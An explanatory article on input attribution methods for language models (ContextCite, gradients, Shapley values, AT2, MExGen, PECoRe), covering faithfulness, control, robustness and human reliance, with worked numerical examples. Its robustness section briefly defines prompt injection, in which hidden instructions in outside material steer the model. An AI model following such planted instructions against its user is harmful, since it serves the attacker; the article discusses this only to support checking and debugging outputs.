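# Using knowledge of which inputs drive a language model's text to control and check it in human-AI work

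## What does it mean to say that an input drove a generated text?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. People use it to answer questions, summarize reports, translate and write code. They usually supply material along with the question, such as a contract, some web pages, a few worked examples or the conversation so far. This material is the context, and the context and question together form the prompt. Input attribution methods score each part of the prompt for its influence on a chosen piece of the model's output. A lawyer who gets a wrong answer about a contract could use these scores to look for the clause behind the error, and then remove it from the prompt, rephrase the question or discard the answer.

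Those uses depend on what it means for a clause to be "behind" an answer. The phrase has several defensible meanings for generated text, and the same clause can score quite differently depending on which one is used. Much of the difficulty comes from how the model generates text.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure picks one, and that token joins the text from which the model computes the next step. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, write the probability of a whole response as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a context C, a question Q and a response R made of the tokens r₁ to rₙ:

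$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36, the product of the three. Over hundreds of tokens, this product becomes extremely small, so researchers usually work with its logarithm, the log-probability, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

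The terms r₁ to rᵢ₋₁ make attribution difficult. Each token a language model generates becomes an input at all later steps, whereas a spam filter's label never goes back into the filter. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) measured this dependence over the course of a response and found that early tokens depend mostly on the prompt, while later tokens depend increasingly on what the model has already written. The last paragraph of a long summary may therefore depend more on the summary's opening than on any single page of the document.

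### From probabilities to scores

To compute an attribution, an analyst first divides the input into units. Cohen-Wang and colleagues allow a unit to be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a word, and mostly use sentences. The method then returns one number per unit. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) offers a simple formula for that number, which compares the probability of the response r given the full prompt p with its probability once the information in one prompt token has dropped out:

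$$A_\mu = \log \frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\Pr(r \mid p \text{ without } p_\mu)}$$

Suppose dropping a token lowers the probability of the answer from 0.36 to 0.09. The token's score is then the natural logarithm of 0.36/0.09, or about 1.39. A token whose removal changes nothing scores zero, and a token whose removal makes the answer more likely gets a negative score. Researchers have many other ways of estimating influence, some of which need far less computation, but most of them also explain changes in a log-probability.

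Users tend to care about one doubtful sentence rather than a whole response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues handle this case by scoring only the tokens of the selected statement, given the context, the question and everything the model wrote before it. Their calculation therefore holds the earlier text fixed.

A score of this kind depends on the exact wording of the generated text. *Usable XAI* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a film review that a model judges favorable. The model might write that the review is positive, or that the audience thinks the movie is great. Removing a sentence from the review could make the model's original wording less likely without changing its verdict. That sentence would then get a high score even though the verdict didn't depend on it.

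An attribution can look sensible without showing what influenced the model. In another example, Wu and colleagues asked a model about the president of France in 1250, and it replied that there was none. The attribution connected the words "president in France" in the reply with "France" and "1250" in the question. Wu and colleagues observe that such explanations agree with human understanding, a property called plausibility. Faithfulness is the match between the scores and what really influenced the model, and an analyst can only establish it by a further test, such as deleting the high-scoring words and measuring how the output changes.

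### Causing a statement and supporting it

In research on language models, the word "attribution" has a second use, where it means a citation. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, gave the two uses separate names and called this one corroborative attribution. It identifies material that supports a statement. The test may require the source to contain the same words, contain a fair paraphrase, or logically imply the statement. None of these tests involves the model, so the same sources would support the statement if a different model had produced it.

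Contributive attribution identifies what caused the model to write the statement. Worledge and colleagues first defined the term for training data, where a document contributes to the extent that a model trained without it would behave differently. In an appendix, they extend the idea to the prompt by asking what the model would have written without a given piece of context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues adopted this second version, which is the one that matters for a person who can edit a prompt but cannot retrain a model.

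The two kinds of attribution give different results when a model misreads its material. Suppose a report states that a clinical trial enrolled 400 patients and that 40 withdrew, and the model writes that the trial enrolled 40. A corroborative method returns no source, because no sentence in the report supports the claim. A contributive method should return the sentence about enrollment and withdrawal, because the model would be unlikely to have produced the number 40 without it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a case of this type to argue that the misread passage is what a person needs to check or correct the statement.

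An input can also support a statement without having driven it. A model may have learned the diameter of the moon in training and state it correctly while an encyclopedia article in the context gives the same figure. The article supports the statement, yet deleting it might change nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues take the absence of any attributed source in such a case as a sign that the statement came from in-weight knowledge, meaning what the model learned in training and can state without the context. A user who thought the answer came from the article would be wrong, but this does no harm as long as the article agrees with what the model learned. If someone corrected a figure in the article, the model might keep giving the old one.

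Worledge and colleagues also propose a contributive test that addresses the problem of wording by comparing the content of the model's output with and without a source. If the model gave the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers with the source and 3,475,000 meters without it, the source would not count as contributive, because the claim is the same. If the model said only "at least 3,000 kilometers" without the source, the source would count. They present the test as a direction for future work, and most methods still measure changes in probability.

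### What an attribution claim has to specify

Even within contributive attribution, the question "which input drove this output?" is incomplete. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until the analyst states five things, which together he calls an Attribution Contract. In his running example, a model is asked to translate "The dog is black" into French and writes "Le chien est noir". An analyst who wants to explain the last word, *noir*, could be asking either of two questions.

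| Element of the contract | What helped the model predict *noir*? | Which part of the prompt accounts for *noir*? |
|---|---|---|
| Score: the model quantity to explain | log-probability of *noir* | log-probability of *noir* |
| Held fixed: what stays in the input but cannot receive a score | nothing | *Le chien est* |
| Output: the text to explain | *noir* | *noir* |
| Generative process: how the model produces text | one token after another | one token after another |
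| Eligible features: what can receive a score | the prompt and *Le chien est* | the prompt only |
| Where the influence concentrates | *Le chien est* | *black* |

Both columns use the same model, sentence and attribution method, and both results are correct. The preceding French words make an adjective likely, and the English word "black" determines which adjective. In the right-hand column, the model still receives *Le chien est* as input when it computes the probability of *noir*, but the analyst has excluded those words from scoring. Nguyen describes another setting in which the output to explain is the whole French sentence, measured by the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and again only the prompt is scored.

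The contract should include the generative process because some language models do not write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts from a masked or noisy sequence and refines all of it over many rounds. If such a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", an analyst can ask in which round "Paris" became fixed, a question that does not apply to the translation example.

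Nguyen tested how much these choices matter on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, using 120 questions from a public question-answering dataset and answers of at most 16 tokens. When every earlier token could receive attribution, the model's own generated tokens received 29% of the total on average, the user's question 25%, and the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the question, 10%. Formatting tokens received the rest. Nguyen then held the generated tokens fixed and scored only the prompt. This changed the ranking of the prompt tokens as well as the totals. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.63, and their top five tokens overlapped by 56% on average.

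The choice of score had a similar effect. Nguyen explained the same generated token by its probability, its log-probability and its logit, the raw number that the model computes before converting it to a probability. The correlations between the resulting rankings ranged from 0.47 to 0.62, even though probability and log-probability always rise and fall together. The evidence comes from one attribution method and, for these comparisons, one small model giving very short answers. The figures may therefore not carry over to long documents or larger systems, but the argument that the questions differ does not depend on them.

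Confusing the questions can lead a person to repair the wrong thing. Nguyen describes the self-attribution fallacy, which is treating influence from the model's own earlier tokens as an answer to a question about the prompt. In Nguyen's example, a practitioner finds an invented fact in a summary and runs an attribution method that scores both the source document and the summary's preceding words. The preceding words receive most of the influence and the document little, so the practitioner wrongly concludes that the document had nothing to do with the error and that the model made it up from its own text. The scores measure what made the next word predictable, and preceding words nearly always contribute to that. To find out which passage of the document explains the invented content, the practitioner has to hold the earlier summary fixed and score only the document. The repair can then focus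 on that passage instead of on how the model generates text.

Holding the earlier text fixed can, however, hide influence that passes through that text. Suppose the model garbled a passage in the first sentence of its summary, and the invented fact in the fourth sentence follows from the garbled version. The passage then affects the fourth sentence mainly through the first, so it may score close to zero when the first sentence is held fixed. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, make this objection to many existing methods, which relate each generated token directly to the prompt and discard the influence that travels through the tokens in between. This loss is serious when a model reasons through intermediate steps. The objection also applies to methods that score a single statement with the response so far held fixed, such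 as the procedure of Cohen-Wang and colleagues. A low score therefore means that the passage had little direct influence on the statement, though its total influence, including through earlier sentences, may have been large.

### Control, robustness and reliance in a cycle of work

If people see attribution scores at all, they see them in the middle of a task. A person writes a question and supplies some context, and the model answers. The person inspects the answer, then accepts it, rejects it, edits it by hand, or edits the prompt and runs the model again. Translators call correcting machine output by hand "post-editing", and programmers do much the same with generated code. Attribution could help during inspection, by directing attention to a doubtful passage, or just afterward, by indicating which part of the prompt to change.

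Control is the user's ability to change the output in an intended way without unwanted changes elsewhere. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) separates miscalibration, where the requested property changes by the wrong amount, from side effects, where some other property changes as well. For example, a user might ask for a text that is easier to read and receive one that is also less formal. Among the models in that evaluation, which included Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's o1 and o3, the larger and newer ones were better calibrated but had side effects of about the same size. Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows that models can get better at making the requested change without getting better at avoiding others. Deleting a sentence that attribution identifies as influential may therefore change the answer without giving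 the user control, which also requires that the rest of the answer stay intact.

Robustness means that the output stays correct when the context contains irrelevant, misleading or hostile material. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention that models often fail to use individual facts correctly in a long context, and that an attacker who alters the context can dictate the response. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in outside material such as a web page, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. Robustness can conflict with control, because a model that responds to every sentence in its context is easy for both its user and an attacker to direct, unless something distinguishes the user's sentences from the attacker's.

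Appropriate reliance is a property of a person's decisions. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) gives a common definition: "relying on the AI when it's correct, and relying on yourself when it's not". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. It also warns against assuming that high reliance is appropriate. Someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will usually be right without having judged anything.

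*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, shows how a single total can hide a drop in how often people catch errors. The advice was correct in 75% of trials. Participants in one condition followed correct advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. In another condition, the rates were 77.4% and 35.4%. Weighting these rates by how often the advice was correct gives appropriate decisions in about 62% of trials in the first condition and about 67% in the second, even though participants in the second caught fewer errors. Studies of reliance therefore need to report the two rates separately.

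Reliance on generated text is harder to measure because a person can keep most of an answer and change one line. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that researchers often treat reliance as a yes-or-no decision about all or part of the output. Other researchers instead compare a person's accuracy when working with the AI to their accuracy when working alone. This shows whether using the AI improved accuracy, but an accurate model could produce that improvement even if the user was inattentive.

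### What would count as evidence that attribution helps

An attribution can be faithful without being useful. In their position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose a standard for usefulness in interpretability, the research field that tries to explain how AI models behave. Input attribution is one branch of this field. They call work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions toward goals outside interpretability, such as better performance, better-calibrated trust and improved safety. They define actions as decisions that people would not have made without the insight.

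Orgad and colleagues grade actionability along two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work describes the action, and validation is how much empirical support the action has. A researcher who displays influential words and suggests that the display could help with debugging offers little of either. A definite rule, such as deleting the highest-scoring sentence and generating the answer again, is concrete, but it remains a hypothesis until someone tries it. Validation is high only once systematic tests show that the rule improves results on the task. Orgad and colleagues also report that at least one reviewer considered the work insufficiently actionable for 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability.

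The definition requires an action that people would not otherwise have taken, so an experiment needs a comparison group that does the same task without the attribution. Users who see highlighted sentences and then fix an error might have fixed it anyway. For changes to a model's output, Orgad and colleagues also require comparison with ordinary alternatives such as better prompting or further training, rather than only with other interpretability methods. They also ask whether an intervention leaves unrelated behavior intact, which corresponds to the side-effects half of control, and whether it works across different models and settings.

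Some researchers object to the whole standard. Orgad and colleagues discuss the view of David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research by arguing that nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. They accept the point and do not ask every study to show an immediate application. The objection is weaker for input attribution, however, because its developers commonly present it as a tool for verifying answers, debugging errors and detecting attacks, and experiments can test those claims.

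The kind of experiment needed depends on who acts on the information about inputs. When a developer chooses whether to install a filter that removes suspicious passages before the model answers, automatic tests on a good range of documents can inform that choice. A translator who looks at highlighted source words makes a new decision at every sentence, and automatic tests cannot establish that the highlights improve those decisions. For uses like the translator's, Orgad and colleagues ask whether the explanations improve people's performance on the task, whether people can understand them, and whether they stay stable when the input changes slightly. They consider studies with human participants critical for assessing performance, because earlier work suggests that explanations do not reliably improve it.

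## How are the driving inputs computed?

The most direct way to find out whether part of an input influenced a text is to remove that part and run the model again. Testing every part of a long input this way takes many runs, so researchers have also developed approximations that use numbers from inside the model. The choice of method often depends on access, since someone who downloads an open model can inspect every number it computes, while a commercial model's application programming interface (API) returns the generated text and, in some cases, log-probabilities.

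### Removing one unit at a time

The simplest form of ablation is leave-one-out. The analyst deletes one sentence from the context, gives the model the shortened context with the question and the original response, and records the drop in the response's log-probability as that sentence's score. The analyst then restores the sentence and repeats the process for each remaining one. Each deletion requires only one forward pass (a single run of the text through the model), because the model computes the probability of every token in the existing response instead of generating a new one.

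Leave-one-out needs only log-probabilities, but it takes one forward pass for every unit. In a sample from TyDi QA, a question-answering dataset that uses whole Wikipedia articles as context, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted 166 sentences per article on average and 872 in the longest. Scoring each word instead of each sentence would take many times more passes.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, keep the one-at-a-time procedure but change the score. They compare the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, not only the token it wrote, with and without the sentence. They measure the difference at each token with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and at most the logarithm of 2, and add up the results over the response. The score therefore also reflects changes among the alternatives that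 the model did not choose. However, it is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a sentence that made the response more likely from one that made it less likely.

Leave-one-out fails when two sentences carry the same information. If the analyst deletes either one, the model can still use the other, so both score close to zero even though the answer depends on them. Deletion can also change the meaning of the text that remains. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the context says John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

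An analyst can avoid leaving gaps in the text by replacing tokens instead of deleting them. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, university course notes on attribution, describes a method called ReAGent that swaps each token for plausible alternatives from another language model. The altered text reads more naturally, but the attribution scores depend partly on which alternatives the other model supplies.

### ContextCite: removing many units at random

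ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, reduces the number of runs by removing many sentences at once in random combinations and then estimating each sentence's contribution statistically. It works as follows:

1. Divide the context into *d* units, usually sentences, and choose a number of ablations *n*.
2. For each ablation, flip a fair coin for every unit to decide whether to keep it. Record the outcome as a list *v* of ones (kept) and zeros (removed).
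3. Give the model the remaining context and the question, and compute the probability *p* of the original response, or of one selected statement in it.
4. Convert this probability to a logit, *y* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
5. Fit a linear model that predicts *y* from *v*.
6. Take the weight that the linear model gives to each unit as that unit's attribution score.

The logit in step 4 is a transformation of the response's probability, and differs from the raw model output of the same name that Nguyen compared with other scores. For step 5, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the LASSO, a form of regression that pushes small weights to exactly zero:

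$$(\hat{w}, \hat{b}) = \arg\min_{w,\,b} \; \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - b - w \cdot v_i\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|$$

The first term penalizes wrong predictions, and the second penalizes large weights. The strength of the second penalty is λ, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues set to 0.01. The number *b* is the predicted logit when the whole context is missing.

An invented example with two sentences, A and B, shows why the logit is useful. Suppose the model returns these values for the original response:

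| Sentences left in the context | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.02 |
| A only | 0 | 0.50 |
| B only | −2 | 0.12 |
| Both | 2 | 0.88 |

Adding A raises the logit by 4 whether or not B is present, and adding B raises it by 2 whether or not A is present. A linear model with a baseline of −4 and weights of 4 for A and 2 for B therefore fits all four rows exactly, except that the penalty shrinks the weights slightly. These weights are the attribution scores. In terms of probability, A adds 0.48 when alone and 0.76 when B is present, so no single number describes its contribution. Probabilities must also lie between 0 and 1, whereas a linear model can predict any value.

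The LASSO keeps the number of runs small. An ordinary regression on 98 sentences would have 99 unknowns and so need at least 99 ablations. ContextCite needed just 32 for a 98-sentence context when explaining a response about the weather in Antarctica by Llama-3-8B, an open model. Two of those sentences accounted for most of the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a generated statement usually depends on a handful of sentences, even in a long context. They also cite a statistical result that the number of ablations needs to grow only in proportion to *k* log *d*, where *k* is the number of sentences that matter and *d* is the number in the context. Going from 100 to 1,000 sentences would raise the requirement by about half if *k* stayed the same.

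Even so, attribution with 32 ablations takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the response. The runs are independent, so a developer with enough hardware can do them all at once. The same runs can also be used for every statement in the response, so attributing a second sentence takes little extra computation. And because ContextCite works on existing text, a user can wait until an answer looks doubtful before running it.

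Duplicated information is a problem for this method too. Suppose A and B state the same fact and either one is enough, so that the four logits in the table become −4, 2, 2 and 2. The best linear fit has a baseline of −2.5 and gives each sentence a weight of 3. These weights correctly show that A and B matter, which leave-one-out would have missed. But the linear model also predicts that deleting only one of them would weaken the response, when it would have no effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend holding back a few ablations and testing whether the linear model predicts them. If it doesn't, the user should not trust the scores.

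The method also becomes less efficient with smaller units. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect word-level attribution to need more ablations, because a statement may depend on many separate words and words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses the results of earlier ablations to choose which sentences to remove next, instead of choosing at random. Its algorithm, CAMAB, maintains an estimate of each sentence's weight and the uncertainty of that estimate. In each round it draws one plausible set of weights, keeps the sentences whose drawn weights are positive, runs the model and updates the estimates. Sentences with uncertain weights get positive draws in some rounds and negative draws in others, so the algorithm keeps testing them, and it uses fewer runs on sentences that clearly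 do not matter.

Pan and colleagues set limits of 20 to 60 model calls and report needing up to 30% fewer calls than existing methods to produce attributions of similar or better quality. They acknowledge that the search can settle on a poor solution when the results are noisy. They think broader sampling may work better when the number of calls is not a concern.

### Shapley values: dividing credit among units

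When two sentences duplicate each other, it is unclear how much credit each should get. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, provides a rule. Imagine adding the units to an empty context one by one in a random order. A unit's Shapley value is the average change that it causes at the moment it joins, taken over all possible orders. For a set *D* of *d* units and a function *f* that gives the model's score for any subset of them, the value of unit *j* is:

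$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{f(S \cup \{j\}) - f(S)}{\binom{d-1}{|S|}}$$

In the example with duplicated facts, a sentence raises the logit by 6 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second, so each sentence has a value of 3, the average. The values add up to the total change of 6. They are also the only scores that satisfy a particular list of fairness conditions, which explains much of their popularity.

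An exact calculation requires running the model on every subset of units. Twenty sentences have just over a million subsets, and 98 sentences have about 3 × 10²⁹, so analysts have to approximate. Kernel SHAP, which is widely used, fits a linear model to random ablations much as ContextCite does, but it gives the most weight to ablations that remove almost everything or almost nothing, whereas ContextCite weights all ablations equally. Another approximation, L-SHAP, uses only combinations of units that are close together in the text. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of units, but it cannot detect that a sentence on the first page and one on the last page are interchangeable.

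*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calculates exact Shapley values by replacing the language model with a simpler predictor. The method stores each token of the context with a numerical representation of the words before it. To predict a token of the response, the predictor finds the stored passages most similar to the text so far and takes a vote among the tokens that followed them. The time needed to compute exact Shapley values for this kind of predictor grows only with the square of the number of tokens. However, the values are exact only for the simpler predictor, and they describe the language model only to the extent that the two behave alike.

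A more general objection applies to all methods that add up separate contributions. Bau Lab cites research from 2024 which found that transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, cannot represent additive functions. In its course notes, the lab concludes that researchers should use SHAP and the related method LIME with caution. The objection also applies to ContextCite, which extends LIME. However, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that when whole sentences are the units, the linear model often predicts new ablations well. These findings are compatible because a model can be non-additive in general and still behave almost additively for one response and one set of sentences, but an analyst has to check this in each case.

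### Gradients: measuring sensitivity to small changes

Gradient methods avoid repeated ablations. A language model converts each input token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The gradient measures how quickly the log-probability of the chosen text would change if each of those numbers changed slightly. A backward pass, which runs the calculation through the model in reverse, produces the gradients for all input tokens at once. The number of passes is therefore the same for ten sentences as for a thousand, although a backward pass takes considerably more time and memory than a forward pass. The analyst needs the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

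Each token has several gradient values, which the analyst must reduce to one score. The gradient norm adds up their absolute values. Gradient times input multiplies each value by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds the products. For a token with the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.5, 0.3), the gradient norm is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and gradient times input is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. The gradient norm measures only how sensitive the output is to the token, so it is never negative, while gradient times input can be.

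Both scores describe the effect of a tiny change in the input, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing the token. The difference is largest when the output has saturated, meaning that it has stopped responding to further increases in an input. Suppose the model's output equals an input *x* until *x* reaches 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 3 the gradient is zero, so both methods give the input a score of zero, even though setting *x* to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

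Integrated gradients addresses saturation by averaging the gradient along a path. The path begins at a baseline input *x′* that stands for missing information and ends at the real input *x*:

$$\text{IG}(x_i) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the path runs from 0 to 3, and the slope is 1 over the first third and 0 over the rest. The average slope is 1/3, and multiplying it by the distance of 3 gives a score of 1, which equals the difference between the model's output at the real input and at the baseline. The scores of all inputs always add up to this difference, a property Bau Lab calls completeness.

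Bau Lab estimates that integrated gradients takes roughly 50 to 300 passes, which can make it require more computation than ContextCite. The analyst also has to choose a baseline, and the scores can change dramatically with that choice. Common baselines include an embedding of all zeros, a padding token and the average of many embeddings. The points between a baseline and a real word usually do not correspond to any word, so the model is processing inputs unlike those in its training. A 2024 variant, Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients, follows a curved path that stays closer to the embeddings of real words.

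### Attention weights and AT2

Transformers already compute numbers that resemble attribution scores. A transformer has many layers, each with several attention heads. When the model processes a token, every head assigns weights to the preceding tokens, and these weights determine how much information the head takes from each. A simple method averages the weights over all heads and layers, then adds up the averages for each sentence. This requires almost no extra computation.

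High attention to a token does not guarantee that the token influenced the output. Information from different tokens mixes as it moves through the layers. By a late layer, the position of the word "contract" may hold information about half the paragraph, and attention to that position says little about the word itself. Attention rollout tries to correct for this mixing by following the weights through the whole network. It averages the heads in each layer ℓ into a matrix *A*, combines this matrix equally with the identity matrix *I* to account for information that bypasses attention, and multiplies the results from layer to layer:

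$$\tilde{A}_\ell = \left(0.5\,A_\ell + 0.5\,I\right)\tilde{A}_{\ell-1}$$

Rollout still weights all heads equally, although some are more informative than others. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) give an example in which Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model, answered a question about a kicker's field goals in an American football game by listing distances of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to these three numbers in the match report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 concentrated on seemingly unrelated words. Averaging over all heads dilutes the signal from the useful ones.

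Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), learns how much each head should count. If *a* is the attention that head *h* in layer ℓ gives to a sentence *s* while the model writes the chosen text, the sentence's score is a weighted sum:

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

The procedure learns the coefficients θ from ablations. For each training example, it removes random parts of the input and records how the logit of the response's probability changes. It adjusts the coefficients until the weighted attention scores predict these changes as well as possible. The same coefficients then work for new prompts without any ablations.

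The coefficients can change which sentence scores highest. Suppose one head gives sentence A a weight of 0.6 and sentence B a weight of 0.1, and a second head gives them 0.1 and 0.7. A plain average gives B the higher score, 0.40 to 0.35. If training has set the coefficients to 0.9 for the first head and 0.05 for the second, A scores 0.545 and B scores 0.125.

AT2 does most of its computation in advance, during training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained it on 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 forward passes. Attributing a new response then took less than half the time of one forward pass and about an eighth of the time of a backward pass. ContextCite at 32 passes per response has no such training step, so AT2 needs less total computation only after roughly 2,000 responses of similar length. AT2 therefore suits a company that wants to attribute every answer its system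 gives, but not a researcher with a dozen doubtful outputs to check.

Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as coefficients learned from the task in question, so a developer may not need special training data. The coefficients have to be retrained for each language model, because the heads differ. AT2 also uses the same coefficients for every prompt, although a head that is informative when the model copies a number may be less informative when the model summarizes an argument.

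### When the model returns only text

Every method so far needs log-probabilities or access to the model's internals. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) propose MExGen, a framework that can also work without either. The analyst changes the input, has the model generate a new output, and measures how similar it is to the original. If removing a sentence changes the output a lot, that sentence gets a high score.

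Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the term "scalarizer" for the function that turns a text into a number. They tested several that work when only the model's text is available. One compares the embeddings of the two outputs as a whole, and another, BERTScore, compares them token by token. A third uses a separate model to estimate whether one output logically implies the other. MExGen can instead use log-probabilities when they are available, and the researchers recommend this because the resulting explanations held up best under different measures. Among the text-only scalarizers, BERTScore produced the explanations closest to those from log-probabilities.

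Comparing texts has an advantage over comparing probabilities, because a good similarity measure gives little weight to a mere change of wording. But the scores then depend on a second model, which may rate "the trial enrolled 40 patients" and "the trial enrolled 400 patients" as nearly identical. Commercial models also often sample their tokens at random, so two outputs can differ even if the input was the same. The analyst has to switch this randomness off or average over several outputs.

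Computation is a bigger concern here than with log-probabilities because the model must generate a new text for every changed input. MExGen limits the number of changed inputs by first scoring large units such as sentences. The analyst, or an automatic rule, selects the few that matter most, and MExGen divides those into phrases or words, leaves the others whole, and scores the mixed set. For an article of 40 sentences with 20 words each, removing every word in turn would take 800 generations. Removing every sentence in turn takes 40. If the analyst then splits the top three sentences into words, the second round has 60 words and 37 sentences, which takes 97 more generations, for a total of 137.

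MExGen can score inputs with leave-one-out, L-SHAP or a variant of LIME called C-LIME, which fits a linear model to random changes. Standard LIME uses thousands of samples regardless of length, but C-LIME limits the number of changed inputs to a multiple of the number of units, such as ten per unit. It also alters only a few units at a time, while ContextCite removes about half the context in each ablation. C-LIME therefore describes the model's behavior close to the original prompt, while ContextCite describes it across all possible subsets of the context. The two can disagree about a sentence that matters only when much of the context is gone.

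In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, significantly more participants thought explanations from BERTScore reflected how the model worked than thought explanations from log-probabilities did. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that the survey measured perception, so the result concerns plausibility more than faithfulness.

### Why this word rather than that one?

People who correct a text often have an alternative in mind. A translator who sees "he" where "she" belongs does not need to know why the model wrote a pronoun, only why it chose the wrong one. Contrastive attribution explains the difference between two candidate words instead of the probability of one. If *t* is the word the model wrote and *u* the alternative, the quantity to explain is:

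$$\log p(t) - \log p(u)$$

Gradient and ablation methods can both explain this difference, so contrastive attribution changes what the analyst explains, not the method used to explain it. In Nguyen's contract, this means choosing a different score.

Suppose a model is translating from Turkish, whose pronoun *o* can mean "he" or "she". The previous sentence mentions the speaker's sister, and the model gives "she" a probability of 0.6 and "he" a probability of 0.3. Without the previous sentence, "she" drops to 0.1 and "he" rises to 0.8. Without the pronoun *o*, the model is less likely to write any pronoun, so both original probabilities halve, to 0.3 for "she" and 0.15 for "he".

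| Removed unit | Ordinary score for "she" | Contrastive score for "she" over "he" |
|---|---|---|
| The previous sentence | 1.79 | 2.77 |
| The pronoun *o* | 0.69 | 0 |

The ordinary score counts *o* as partly important because *o* made a pronoun likely. This effect cancels out in the contrastive score, and only the sentence about the sister remains. But the result depends on the alternative. Comparing "she" with "the doctor" would pick out the inputs that favor a pronoun over a noun, and *o* would become important again.

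Contrastive attribution requires someone to choose the word to explain and the alternative to compare it with. PECoRe, a framework for machine translation, automates both choices. *From Insights to Impact* (Sarti, 2026), a summary of the author's dissertation on interpretability in translation, describes its two steps. PECoRe first compares the model's predictions with and without the context to find the output tokens that are sensitive to it. It then uses contrastive attribution to trace each of these tokens to the cues in the context that account for it, comparing the token with a realistic alternative, such as the word the model would have written without the context.

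The first step makes its comparison with measures from information theory, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all possible next tokens, where *p* is a token's probability with the context and *q* is its probability without it. In the Turkish example, the divergence is 0.78 at the pronoun, if all other words share the remaining probability of 0.1 in the same way in both cases. It would be close to zero for the next word, "is", because the sentence about the sister has no bearing on that word. PECoRe would therefore select "she" and skip "is". In the second step, it would compare "she" with "he" and trace the choice to the mention of the sister.

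Sarti reports that PECoRe exposed weaknesses in popular multilingual systems. It traced some errors in grammatical gender to pronouns that the system had connected with the wrong noun, and showed that some systems at times relied too heavily on their own earlier translation. Sarti and his co-workers later adapted the approach to question answering in a method called MIRAGE, which links the tokens of an answer to the retrieved documents that influenced them and cites those documents.

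The first step saves the user from examining every word, but it can miss some influence. If a document only confirms what the model learned in training, PECoRe selects nothing, even if the model used the document.

### Toolkits and access

Existing libraries implement these methods. Inseq, a Python toolkit by Sarti and colleagues, offers gradient, attention and ablation methods for many open models and can attribute each generated token separately. Captum, a general library for explaining neural networks, includes a version of LIME for generated text and lets users define their own input units. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that it cannot handle a model that returns only text, because it adds up the log-probabilities of the output tokens.

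Which methods a person can use therefore depends on what the model's provider makes available.

| Method | Access needed | Computation for one response |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | log-probability of the original response | one forward pass per unit |
| ContextCite | log-probability of the original response | 32 or more forward passes |
| Gradient norm, gradient times input | model weights | one forward and one backward pass |
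| Integrated gradients | model weights | roughly 50 to 300 passes |
| AT2 | attention weights, and ablations for training | less than one forward pass, after training |
| MExGen with text comparison | generated text | at least one new text per unit |

All of these methods are possible with an open model. Those that need weights or attention can't be used with closed commercial models, whose support for log-probabilities in 2026 appears to be patchy and shrinking. Most of the evidence about log-probability support comes from developers' posts on the companies' forums, which are less reliable than official documentation but often include the error messages.

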